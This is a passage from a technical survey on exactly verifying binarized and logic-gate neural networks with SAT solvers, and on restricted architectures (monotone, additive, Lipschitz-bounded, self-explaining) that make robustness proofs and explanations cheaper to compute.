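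The weights and outputs come from the sign function, which gives gradient descent no usable slope. The usual solution is to keep a real-valued copy of each weight, use only its sign when running the network, and compute gradients as if the sign function were the identity.

### From a neuron to a counting rule

A binarized neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights and adds up the results. It then applies batch normalisation, which after training amounts to multiplying by one constant and adding another, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero. Take a neuron with four inputs, weights $(+1, -1, +1, -1)$ and constants 0.5 and −0.3. Its output $y$ is 1 exactly when

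$$0.5\,(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4) - 0.3 \ge 0.$$

A short derivation from Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, turns this into a rule about counting.

1. Move the constants to the right, which gives $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4 \ge 0.6$. (If the multiplier were negative, the inequality would change direction.)
2. Write $\lnot x$ for $1 - x$, and replace each $-x$ with $\lnot x - 1$. This gives $x_1 + \lnot x_2 + x_3 + \lnot x_4 \ge 2.6$.
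3. The left side is now a count, so it is a whole number, and the bound can be rounded up to 3.

The neuron therefore outputs 1 exactly when at least three of four statements hold: $x_1$ is on, $x_2$ is off, $x_3$ is on, $x_4$ is off. Five of the 16 possible inputs meet this condition. A rule of this form is called a cardinality constraint. The translation is exact, and an input with weight zero does not appear in the constraint.

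Standard SAT solvers accept only clauses, each of which is an "or" of variables and negated variables. This neuron needs ten. If $y$ is 1, at most one statement fails, so every pair of statements includes a true one, which takes six clauses. If $y$ is 0, at most two statements hold, so every three include a false one, which takes four. For a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, the same method would need about $10^{29}$ clauses for the first half alone. Encoders therefore add helper variables $r_{i,j}$, meaning "at least $j$ of the first $i$ statements hold", and link them by

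$$r_{i,j} \Leftrightarrow r_{i-1,j} \lor (l_i \land r_{i-1,j-1}),$$

where $l_i$ is the $i$-th statement. The number of helper variables and clauses grows with the number of inputs times the threshold.

To check local robustness, the verifier joins the rules for all neurons into one formula and adds the conditions that the input lies within the allowed radius and that the network misclassifies it. Any solution of this formula is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the network is robust at that point.

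### The first encodings

In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) published the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network. Cheng and colleagues developed one independently. Narodytska's group encoded a network with 500 hidden neurons in four layers that classified 95.7% of MNIST images correctly. Even at that size, the formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

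With a limit of 300 seconds per image, the SAT solver settled between 180 and 191 of 200 MNIST queries, depending on the perturbation radius. An integer programming solver settled between 130 and 165. However, many of the settled queries showed that the network was not robust. For digits on photographic backgrounds, the best method proved 138 of 200 images robust when each pixel could change by one grey level, 21 when it could change by three, and 4 when it could change by five.

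Larger networks needed a different design. In *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (2020), Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues identified two obstacles. Ordinary binarized networks have no zero weights, so every rule counts all of the previous layer's neurons. A solver can also infer little from a rule while the neuron's output is unknown. In the four-input example, if $x_1$ is off and the solver knows that $y$ is 1, it can infer that the other three statements hold, but if $y$ is unknown, it can infer nothing.

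To shorten the rules, they used ternary quantization, which sets a weight to zero during training whenever its real-valued copy is close to zero. To settle more outputs in advance, they adapted the tanh stability loss of Xiao and colleagues, and this fixed about 40% of the neurons' outputs on average. The table gives the results for an MNIST network with 1,100 hidden neurons, with formula sizes for a radius of five grey levels.

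| Training | Standard accuracy | Nonzero parameters | Variables in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binarized | 96.5% | 623,000 | mostly ran out of memory |
| Sparse | 96.4% | 32,000 | 63,000 |
| Sparse + stability loss | 95.9% | 32,000 | 42,000 |
| Sparse + ℓ1 penalty | 96.0% | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Sparse + both | 95.2% | 20,000 | 11,000 |

Making the network sparse removed 95% of the parameters with almost no loss of accuracy and made the queries solvable. The solver then settled at least 95% of the queries within 100 seconds in all but one setting across three datasets. Adding the stability loss made the solver another three to six times faster, but could also make the network easier to attack. At a radius of five grey levels, the solver found adversarial examples for 13 of 100 MNIST images on the network trained with the ℓ1 penalty alone, and for 43 on the network trained with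 both the penalty and the stability loss.

### A solver that counts

Jia and Rinard changed both the solver and the training. Their solver, MiniSatCS, handles cardinality constraints directly, without helper variables. For each neuron it keeps count of how many statements are already known to be true and how many are known to be false. For the four-input neuron, it can then apply four rules:

- If three statements are true, $y$ is 1.
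- If two are false, $y$ is 0.
- If $y$ is 1 and one statement is false, the other three are true.
- If $y$ is 0 and two statements are true, the other two are false.

On one large MNIST network, MiniSatCS took 0.66 seconds per query on average. MiniSat, the solver it extends, took 226 seconds with the helper variables, and the fastest of the other solvers took 34 seconds.

**Balanced sparsity.** Ternary quantization tends to leave convolutional layers dense. These layers apply the same few weights at every position in the image, so each nonzero weight appears in many constraints. Jia and Rinard's alternative, BinMask, gives each weight a second trainable number, called the mask. The weight keeps its sign if the mask is positive and becomes zero otherwise, and a small penalty pulls positive masks towards zero. Training can therefore remove a weight independently of its sign.

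On a small MNIST network, the two methods gave nearly the same overall sparsity, 81% for ternary quantization and 84% for BinMask. But in the two convolutional layers, ternary quantization set only 16% and 40% of the weights to zero, while BinMask set 91% and 90%. The average solve time was 756 seconds with ternary quantization and 0.002 seconds with BinMask, and accuracy was a quarter of a percentage point lower with BinMask.

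**Low bounds.** BinMask was not enough for a larger network. With adversarial training at a radius of 0.3, 65% of the test queries still ran past a one-hour limit. Jia and Rinard therefore also penalised large bounds in the cardinality constraints. "At least three of four statements hold" is the same as "at most one of the four opposite statements holds", so every rule can take the form "at most $b$". With a small $b$, a few true statements are enough to settle the neuron's output. The penalty is

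$$\eta \,\max(b - 5,\, 0),$$

where $\eta$ sets its strength. The table shows its effect on the large network, with the times averaged over 40 images.

| Task | $\eta$ | Average bound | Solve time | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% | 89.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.00001 | 4.3 | 33 s | 97.37% | 87.60% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% | 87.82% |
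| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.91% | 15.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.00001 | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.80% | 27.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0005 | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.17% | 24.69% |

On CIFAR-10, even the weakest penalty lowered standard accuracy by 13 percentage points, although the network also withstood more attacks. Raising the penalty further lowered accuracy by almost six more points and barely sped up the solver.

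**Better gradients for attacks.** Adversarial training needs strong attacks, and PGD attacks need useful gradients. A common rule for binarized networks passes a gradient back through the sign function only if its input $r$ lies between −1 and 1. With this rule, training produced a large CIFAR-10 network on which the attack worked badly. The network appeared to withstand attacks on 22.79% of images, but the verifier showed that it was robust on only 11.13%.

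Jia and Rinard instead multiply the gradient by $1 - \tanh^2(\alpha r)$, which falls off smoothly. At the start of each epoch, they choose the $\alpha$ that makes the attack succeed most often. This method, adaptive gradient cancelling, raised certified accuracy to 20.08%. Certified accuracy rose to 22.55% when, in the last ten epochs, they also trained on adversarial examples that PGD had missed but the verifier had found.

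### The speed-up and the accuracy paid for it

Jia and Rinard compared their binarized networks with the real-valued networks of Xiao and colleagues, which had the same layers. Verifying the binarized networks was between 338 and 2,441 times faster, including the time to set up each query.

| Task | Network | Certified accuracy, binarized | Certified accuracy, real-valued | Standard accuracy, binarized | Standard accuracy, real-valued | Speed-up (about) |
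|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 89.29% | 94.33% | 97.44% | 98.68% | 340 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 91.68% | 95.6% | 97.46% | 98.95% | 1,410 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 66.42% | 80.68% | 94.31% | 97.33% | 490 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 77.59% | 59.6% | 96.36% | 97.54% | 1,730 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 26.13% | 45.93% | 46.58% | 61.12% | 2,440 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 30.49% | 41.4% | 47.35% | 61.41% | 2,090 |
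| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 18.93% | 20.27% | 37.75% | 40.45% | 1,860 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 22.55% | 19.8% | 35.00% | 42.81% | 2,370 |

Jia and Rinard describe the certified accuracy as comparable in most cases. This is generous for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the largest speed-up came with a 20-point drop in certified accuracy. The binarized networks had higher certified accuracy in only two rows, both for the large network. On MNIST, the large binarized network's advantage was due to the real-valued verifier's timeouts, and the small real-valued network did better than either large one. The binarized networks had lower standard accuracy in every row.

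The real-valued results came from Xiao and colleagues' paper, so some of the speed-up may be due to different computers. Real-valued methods have also improved since then. MTL-IBP reaches 63.2% certified accuracy at 2/255, about twice that of the best binarized network in the table.

No query on the binarized networks timed out, so their certified accuracy is their exact robust accuracy on the test images. Comparing it with accuracy under attack shows how many vulnerable images the attack misses. The small MNIST network at 0.3 withstood PGD on 80.70% of images but was robust on only 66.42%. Attacks can also rank networks wrongly. Tested at a radius of 0.1, the large MNIST network trained at 0.1 did better against PGD than the one trained at 0.3 (95.47% against 94.82%), but it was robust on fewer images (91.68% against 93.71%).

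Fast exact answers also allow more complicated queries. Jia and Rinard combined their two MNIST networks into a system that rejects an image unless both give it the same class. A successful attack must therefore make both networks output the same wrong class. At a radius of 0.3, this was possible for 17.21% of images, compared with 22.41% for the large network alone. The system classified 93.32% of unperturbed images correctly.

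### Rounding the inputs

A SAT solver also requires inputs with a limited number of values. Jia and Rinard round each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step, slightly more than twice the largest radius they test. The step is 0.61 on MNIST, which leaves three possible values, and 0.064 on CIFAR-10, which leaves 17 values per colour. On MNIST, a black pixel that an attacker brightens by 0.3 still rounds to black, so no attack at that radius can change the black background. Part of the measured robustness therefore comes from the rounding.

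Rounding hardly affected accuracy in these experiments, but it could reduce accuracy more on a task that depends on small differences, such as reading a sensor. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2025) presents a method that accepts continuous inputs. The method solves a relaxed version of the problem instead of calling a SAT solver, so it is incomplete.

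### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier is a complicated program and may contain bugs. If it reports an adversarial example, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. A report that no adversarial example exists is harder to check. To help catch bugs, verifiers can be tested on problems with known answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 100 such problems, made by turning 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks. These tests can expose a faulty verifier but cannot confirm its answer to a new query.

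In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) have the solver write a proof, which a separate program checks. The proof is a list of clauses, each following by simple inference from earlier clauses and the neurons' rules, and it ends with a contradiction.

For example, suppose the four-input neuron must output 1, $x_2$ must be on whenever $x_1$ is, and $x_4$ must be on whenever $x_3$ is. A proof that these constraints cannot all hold takes two steps.

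1. **$x_1$ is off.** To check this, assume that $x_1$ is on. Then $x_2$ is on too, so the statement "$x_2$ is off" fails. The neuron allows only one failure, so $x_3$ must be on and $x_4$ off, which breaks the second rule.
2. **Contradiction.** Since $x_1$ is off, one statement has already failed. The others must hold, so again $x_3$ is on and $x_4$ is off, which breaks the second rule.

The checker never has to search, because the proof already lists the right steps. It can therefore be much simpler than the solver, and Yang and colleagues formally verified theirs down to its machine code. However, the checker would not detect a mistake in translating the network into the formula.

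The benchmark contained 125 robustness queries with no adversarial example. The solver settled all of them, and the checker confirmed 124 within the 500-second limit. The best combination of general-purpose tools confirmed only 77. Another solver settled 123 queries, but its checker confirmed only 67 of the proofs in time, so a fast solver is not enough if its proofs are slow to check.

Yang and colleagues found a subtle bug in their solver during development by running its proofs through the checker. The solver sometimes reversed the statements in a neuron's rule without updating its record of which ones to watch, so it drew false conclusions.

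They also certify approximate counts, such as the number of adversarial examples within a given distance of an input. The counter adds random constraints, each of which removes about half of the solutions, until few enough remain to list. If 30 solutions remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is $30 \times 2^{20}$, or about 31 million. The checker confirms the listed solutions and the proof that there are no others. With the default settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. The program certified 827 of 960 counts within 5,000 seconds each, compared with 41 for the earlier method based on clauses.

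Yang and colleagues noted in 2025 that verifiers for ordinary, real-valued neural networks had no fully verified proof checker.

### Logic-gate networks

Binarized neurons still need counting rules in the SAT encoding, because each one adds up many inputs. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) instead builds the network from two-input logic gates such as AND and XOR. The connections are random and fixed, and there are no weights, so training only chooses which of the 16 possible functions each gate computes.

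To make this choice by gradient descent, Petersen and colleagues let every value lie between 0 and 1 and treat it as a probability. AND becomes $ab$, and XOR becomes $a + b - 2ab$. Each gate has 16 trainable numbers, which determine how likely each function is, and its output is the average over all 16. Suppose a gate with inputs 0.9 and 0.2 is currently 70% XOR and 30% AND. XOR gives 0.74 and AND gives 0.18, so the gate outputs

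$$0.7 \times 0.74 + 0.3 \times 0.18 = 0.572.$$

After training, each gate keeps only its most likely function. Most gates have converged to one function by then, and on MNIST, discarding the others changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The last layer has a group of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most gates outputting 1.

This design suits a SAT solver. Each gate has a truth table with four rows, so it needs at most four short clauses. Only the comparison between classes requires counting.

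### Fairness for every possible applicant

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used logic gate networks for queries that cover every possible input, including global fairness and global robustness. Global fairness requires the same prediction for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender. Global robustness requires the same prediction for two people whose numerical features are close and whose other features match.

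Almost any useful classifier fails the second test somewhere, because similar inputs can lie on either side of the boundary between two classes. Kresse and colleagues therefore require the property only where the network is confident. They define confidence as the winning class's share of all the output gates that are on. If 120 gates are on for one class and 30 for the other, the confidence is 0.8. For a threshold $\kappa$, the property is

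$$\forall x, x':\; \text{similar}(x, x') \land \operatorname{conf}(x) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x').$$

The encoding works as follows.

1. Turn each person's features into bits. A number in the third of five ranges becomes 11100, so nearby numbers differ in few bits.
2. Write out the network's gates twice, once for each person.
3. Sort the output bits for each class, using a small circuit. The $k$-th sorted bit then shows whether at least $k$ gates are on, which makes the scores easy to compare.
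4. Require the two people to be similar, the confidence for the first to exceed $\kappa$, and the predicted classes to differ. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the property holds for everyone.

Repeating this with different thresholds gives the lowest $\kappa$ for which the property holds, to within 0.05.

Kresse and colleagues tested five tabular tasks: German Credit, Law School, COMPAS (criminal defendants), and two versions of the Adult income data, with two and five income classes. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, and each search for a threshold had an eight-hour limit. For fairness by gender and ethnicity, every search finished on the four tasks other than German Credit. On German Credit, the searches ran out of time for networks with more than 100 gates per layer, except the gender search for one with 150 gates per layer. German Credit has 16 features,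 while the other tasks have seven to nine.

The size of the last layer affected verification time the most. On the Adult dataset, enlarging only the last layer to 300 gates made verification much slower, while enlarging only the earlier layers had little effect. But the larger last layer also gave better accuracy, 83.4% compared with 82.6%.

A proved threshold can also be meaningless. For robustness on Adult, when each number could move by four or five ranges, no possible input reached the confidence threshold that the search returned, so the guarantee covered nobody. For fairness, Kresse and colleagues checked that at least one input reached the threshold, but that is a weak requirement. A developer should also report what share of real applicants the guarantee covers.

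### Larger networks

The main difficulty for binary designs is still accuracy on harder data. The first logic-gate networks reached only 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because their connections were random and did not reflect which pixels are adjacent. They also worked well only up to six layers, and training one with 5 million gates took 90 hours on a single GPU.

*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) raised accuracy to 86.29% with 61 million gates. It applied small trees of gates across the image, as a convolutional network applies its filters. It also started training with each gate mostly passing on its first input unchanged, so that gradients could reach the early layers. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cut the trainable parameters per gate to a quarter and the number of training steps by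 a factor of 8.5. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) lists further extensions, including learned connections, recurrent networks and time series.

These advances make logic-gate networks more accurate or easier to train, but not necessarily easy to verify. Verification is still NP-complete in the worst case for both binarized and logic-gate networks. The largest networks that Kresse and colleagues verified had 900 gates, and verification exceeded the eight-hour limit for most of their German Credit networks with 450 gates. A network of 61 million gates would need up to 244 million clauses, or twice as many for a query that compares two inputs.

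## Restricting the architecture so that explanations are cheap to compute

Stable ReLUs, tight bounds and binarized units make each verification query faster, but computing an explanation takes many queries. Restricting how features can combine inside the network can reduce the number of queries or replace them with ordinary runs of the network.

### Monotone networks

A network is monotone if raising a feature never lowers the score. The simplest way to get one is to forbid negative weights. In *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*, El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022) trained fully connected networks in the usual way but set every negative weight to zero after each training step. Biases can still be negative. A feature that should lower the score, such as debt, enters the network with its sign reversed.

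Take a loan network with three features, each between 0 and 10: income $I$, savings $S$, and $D$, which is 10 minus the applicant's debt. It approves a loan if the score is at least 8, where

$$\text{score} = 2\max(I + D - 10,\,0) + \max(S - 2,\,0).$$

An applicant with income 8, savings 5 and debt 2 scores $12 + 3 = 15$ and gets the loan. We can explain the approval by freeing the features one at a time and setting each free feature to its worst value.

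1. Free savings. With savings of 0 the score is 12, still an approval, so savings drop out.
2. Free debt as well. With a debt of 10 the score is 0, so debt stays in the explanation.
3. Free income instead. With an income of 0 the score is again 0, so income stays too.

An income of 8 and a debt of 2 therefore guarantee approval. One run with savings set to 0 was enough to cover every possible level of savings, because higher savings never lower the score. The procedure of Marques-Silva and colleagues tests both the lowest and the highest values of the free features, but for a yes-or-no decision it is enough to test the lowest values for an approval or the highest for a refusal.

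Suppose another applicant has income 3, savings 1 and debt 5, and is refused with a score of 0. The score would be 8 with savings of 10, or 10 with an income of 10. Either would be enough for approval, so both features stay in the explanation. With no debt the score would be 6, which is still a refusal, so debt drops out and the explanation is that this income and these savings guarantee a refusal whatever the debt.

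This applicant may also want to know what to change. To find this, Marques-Silva and colleagues run the procedure in reverse. They start with every feature at its best value and return them one at a time to the applicant's real values, as long as the network still approves the loan. Returning income to 3 leaves a score of 14, and returning debt to 5 leaves 8. Returning savings to 1 lowers the score to 0, so savings are the one feature that has to change.

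### What non-negative weights rule out

A ReLU network without negative weights is convex, as Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*. In the loan example, this means that an extra unit of income can never help less than the unit before it, so the network cannot learn that extra income matters less to someone who is already rich. The network must also refuse anyone halfway between two applicants it refuses. For example, if it refuses someone with an income of 10 and no savings, and someone with savings of 10 and no income, it must refuse someone with 5 of each.

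El Harzli and colleagues tested a network with non-negative weights on loan data with 28 features. It predicted defaults with 60% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best published model. They expected some loss of accuracy, because not every feature in these data is consistently associated with a higher or lower risk of default.

The explanations were quick to compute, taking 5 seconds on average, but were of little use because they contained an average of 27.6 of the 28 features. They were this long because the fixed features had to guarantee the decision for every possible value of the others. Explanations of what would change the decision were much shorter, averaging 1.8 features.

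The smallest sufficient reasons may be shorter than 27.6 features. El Harzli and colleagues set all features to their worst values and then restore them in order of their individual effects until the original decision returns. They present a proof that this finds the smallest reason in polynomial time for ReLU networks, but the proof contains an error. Take the score

$$\max(x_1 + x_2 - 1,\,0) + \max(x_3 + x_4 - 1,\,0),$$

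with approval at 1, and an applicant for whom all four features are 1. The first two features are a sufficient reason. But restoring any single feature leaves the score at 0, so all four tie, and the algorithm may restore the first, the third and then the second, which gives a reason of three features. The problem is in fact NP-hard for these networks too, because the vertex-cover network from the section on choosing the query has only non-negative weights once one reverses its features and swaps its two answers.

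### Certifying that a network is monotone

Liu, Han and colleagues allow negative weights and prove monotonicity after training.

1. Train with a penalty on negative slopes. At each step, sample 1,024 random inputs, compute how the output changes with each feature that should be monotone, and penalise the square of any negative slope.
2. Search for the lowest slope over all possible inputs. For a network with one hidden layer, the slope for feature $\ell$ is $\sum_i a_i w_{i\ell} z_i$, where $w_{i\ell}$ and $a_i$ are the weights into and out of neuron $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. This makes the search a mixed-integer linear program.
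3. If the lowest slope is at least zero, stop. Otherwise increase the penalty and train again.

The solver can stop early if it finds a lower bound of zero or more. For deeper networks, Liu, Han and colleagues check the layers two at a time. If every pair is monotone, so is the whole network. A monotone network can still fail this test, so they also apply the penalty to each pair during training.

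The search in step 2 is necessary because a penalty at sampled points does not guarantee monotonicity elsewhere. Liu, Han and colleagues trained a network with the penalty on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants in which the score should be monotone in four of the 13 features. For one defendant, the score looked monotone when plotted against each of the four features separately, but lowering several of them together raised it.

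Certified networks can also be more accurate than networks with non-negative weights. Liu, Han and colleagues' certified networks had a lower average error on 27 test functions of two variables.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is coNP-complete. But a developer has to certify monotonicity only once, before deployment. If all features are monotone, every later explanation then takes only ordinary runs of the network. If some are not, a verifier can set the free monotone features to their worst values but still has to search over the other free features.

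### Additive networks

Monotonicity makes a sufficient reason easy to check, but the smallest one remains hard to find. In an additive network, checking a reason still takes a verifier, but finding the smallest becomes easy. Such a network has a separate small network $f_i$ for each feature and adds up their outputs:

$$F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Training needs no special loss, because the architecture alone enforces the restriction. Each $f_i$ can be any curve, but the architecture allows no interactions between inputs, so the effect of income on the score cannot depend on the applicant's debt.

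Suppose the network approves a loan if $F(x) \ge 0$, and free features may move by up to $\varepsilon$. The most that freeing feature $i$ can cost is

$$\Delta_i = f_i(x_i) - \min_{|z - x_i| \le \varepsilon} f_i(z).$$

Since the features do not interact, the worst-case drop in $F(x)$ from freeing several features is the sum of their separate worst-case drops. A set of fixed features is therefore a sufficient reason for an approval exactly when the worst-case drops of the free features add up to no more than $F(x)$. Freeing the features with the smallest drops first keeps the number of fixed features as low as possible.

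For example, let the score be 4 and the costs 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 6. The three smallest costs total 3.5, and adding a fourth would exceed 4, so the smallest sufficient reason consists of the remaining two features. The usual procedure, which frees features in an arbitrary order, might free the feature with cost 3 first and then the one with cost 1. It could then free no others, so its sufficient reason would have three features.

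Computing $\Delta_i$ exactly can be slow, but the method in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) only needs to rank the $\Delta_i$ by size.

1. Compute a rough range for the minimum of each $f_i$.
2. Halve each range repeatedly, each time asking a verifier whether $f_i$ stays above the midpoint. Stop when the ranges for the costs no longer overlap.
3. Sort the features by cost.
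4. Use binary search to find how many of the low-cost features can be free. Each step takes one verification query on the whole network.

With 30 features, step 4 takes about five queries. Step 2 takes more, but each query checks a tiny network with one input, and the features can all be processed in parallel. If a range starts with a width of 8 and the nearest costs differ by 0.01, about ten halvings are enough. Costs that are closer together take more halvings to separate. In the worst case, the number of queries for a ReLU network is proportional to the number of digits needed to write down the model.

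Bassan and colleagues compared this with the usual procedure, using the α,β-CROWN verifier for both. One version of the usual procedure took the features in their listed order, and the other started with those the output was least sensitive to. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to compute it.

| Dataset | Smallest reason | Listed order | Sensitivity order |
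|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On HELOC, the new method was slower, but its explanations were much shorter. Even on these small models, an explanation takes between half a minute and five minutes to compute.

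People usually interpret additive networks by plotting each $f_i$, but these plots are not a reliable substitute for a verifier. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, an explanation took only 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier confirmed just 31% of the explanations on Credit and 25% on HELOC. Sampling can miss a narrow dip in a curve, and a small error in one curve can change the predicted class when the sum is close to the threshold.

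### What interactions cost

Refaeli and colleagues extended the method to networks with components for pairs or larger groups of features. Finding the smallest reason becomes hard again in these networks, because two components may share a free feature, and their worst cases cannot both occur if they require different values of it.

Their example has three yes-or-no features with values (1, 0, 1). One component takes the first two features as input and another takes the last two. When only the middle feature can change, the components give −2 and 3 if it is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1, so the total is always 1 and the decision cannot change. Adding each component's worst case gives −4, but that would require the middle feature to be 0 and 1 at once. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds for the same reason.

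Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this.

**Strong sufficiency** uses the pessimistic sum and requires the decision to hold even if each component has its own copy of the shared feature. Every reason that passes this test is valid, but it may be longer than necessary. A verifier bounds how much each component can weaken the decision for every combination of free features, and an integer program then picks the smallest set of features to fix. The program runs once with the lower bounds and once with the upper bounds. If the two answers have different sizes, the verifier tightens the bounds.

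One option is to train the network with interactions sparse enough that the features fall into small separate groups, for instance with at most four features each. Treating each group as a single component removes the conflict, because no two groups share a feature. The result is the smallest sufficient reason in the ordinary sense.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both on nine tabular datasets, using models with components for single features and pairs of features. Strong sufficiency was faster than both versions of the usual procedure on eight datasets, but gave the shortest explanations on only four. On the Adult income data, it took 63 seconds on average and kept 26% of the features, while the usual procedure in listed order took 2,200 seconds and kept 45%. On COMPAS, it took 26 seconds but kept 51% of the features, while the usual procedure in sensitivity order kept 40%.

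The sparse networks gave the shortest explanations on all nine datasets and the fastest on seven. Leaving out most interactions lowered their accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with the networks with all pairs. Their explanations took longest on the Adult dataset, at 867 seconds each.

Explanations soon take much longer to compute as the groups of interacting features grow. On a bike-sharing dataset, accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs to 91.8% with groups of three and 93.0% with groups of four. Refaeli and colleagues' method solved every case with pairs and triples, but solved far fewer in time with groups of four. A developer should therefore add interactions only where they clearly improve accuracy, and keep them in separate groups.

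### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

A further restriction limits how fast the output can change. Measure the size of an input change by the largest change in any one feature. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if no class score ever changes by more than $L$ times the size of the input change. Within a radius $\varepsilon$, the winning score can then fall by at most $L\varepsilon$ and another can rise by at most $L\varepsilon$. The prediction is therefore safe as long as

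$$\varepsilon < \frac{f_y(x) - \max_{i \ne y} f_i(x)}{2L}.$$

If $L = 1$ and the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.5, no change smaller than 0.2 per feature can alter the class. One run of the network gives this radius, without a search or any bounds on hidden neurons.

$L = 1$ is guaranteed if no layer magnifies the largest change in its inputs. A ReLU never does, and a weighted sum doesn't if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. But this limit on the weights makes some simple functions hard to build. The usual ReLU formula for the larger of two numbers, $b + \max(a - b, 0)$, starts with $a - b$, whose weights have absolute values that add up to 2.

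SortNet (Zhang et al., 2022) gets around this by sorting. Each neuron adds a bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and then computes a weighted sum with total weight at most 1. Sorting does not increase the largest change either. A neuron that puts all its weight on the first sorted value returns the largest one directly.

Melis and colleagues compare SortNet's published results with those of ReLU networks trained with certified training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.4%, compared with 35.8% for the best ReLU network, and its standard accuracy is also about a point higher. Its certified accuracy is lower on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (56.9% compared with 65.1%) and on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 (18.2% compared with 28.2%). On MNIST it is less than a point lower at both radii. A possible reason for the lower accuracy at small radii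 is that SortNet's Lipschitz limit applies to all inputs, including those far from any real image, while certified training restricts the network only near the training images.

A Lipschitz limit helps much more with local robustness than with explanations, because the bound is the same however many features are free. If the requested radius is below the safe radius, the empty set is a sufficient reason. If it is above, the bound cannot prove that any proper subset of the features is sufficient. A separate constant $L_j$ for each feature would be more useful, because a set of fixed features would then be sufficient whenever $2\varepsilon$ times the sum of the free features' constants is below the gap between the top two scores. One could free the features with the smallest constants first, as in an additive network, though the resulting reason might not be the smallest.

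### Networks that output their own explanations

Monotone and additive networks suit tabular data better than photographs or text, where the meaning of a pixel or word depends on the other pixels or words. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) introduces sufficient subset training, which lets the network combine features freely and trains it to output a candidate sufficient reason with each prediction.

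The network has a second output that assigns each feature a score between 0 and 1. The features that score at least 0.5 form the proposed reason $S$. Each training step runs the network twice.

1. Run the network on the input $x$ to get a prediction and a set $S$.
2. Build a masked input that keeps the features in $S$ and replaces the rest.
3. Run the network on the masked input and compare the two predictions.

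The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises the network if its prediction changes when the input is masked. The third is the sum of the numbers in the second output, which keeps $S$ small. Without it, the network could select every feature. Bassan, Eliav and Gur set $\lambda$ to 1 and tuned only $\xi$.

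The replacement values in step 2 depend on what the explanation should guarantee. They can be random values, a fixed baseline such as black pixels, or the result of a PGD attack that changes only the features outside $S$. The table shows results for the attack version with a radius of 0.12. The other three methods search for explanations of ordinarily trained networks. They are Anchors, SIS (which looks for small sufficient subsets), and a gradient-based search. Size is the average share of the image in the explanation. Faithfulness is the share of test images on which an attack on the pixels outside the explanation failed to change the prediction.

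| Method | MNIST size | MNIST faithfulness | CIFAR-10 size | CIFAR-10 faithfulness | ImageNet size | ImageNet faithfulness | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 20.9% | 86.5% | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 s |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 0.9% | 84.6% | 0.2% | 77.3% | 262 s |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 60.7% | 92.4% | 79.0% | 90.9% | 267 s |
| Self-explaining network | 1.4% | 99.3% | 13.0% | 90.4% | 0.5% | 80.9% | 0.0001 s |

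The self-explaining network was by far the fastest, because it produces an explanation along with each prediction. It gave the best explanations on MNIST by both measures. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its explanations were tiny but failed on almost one image in five. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST and fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. Training took at least twice as much computation as usual, and more when it included attacks.

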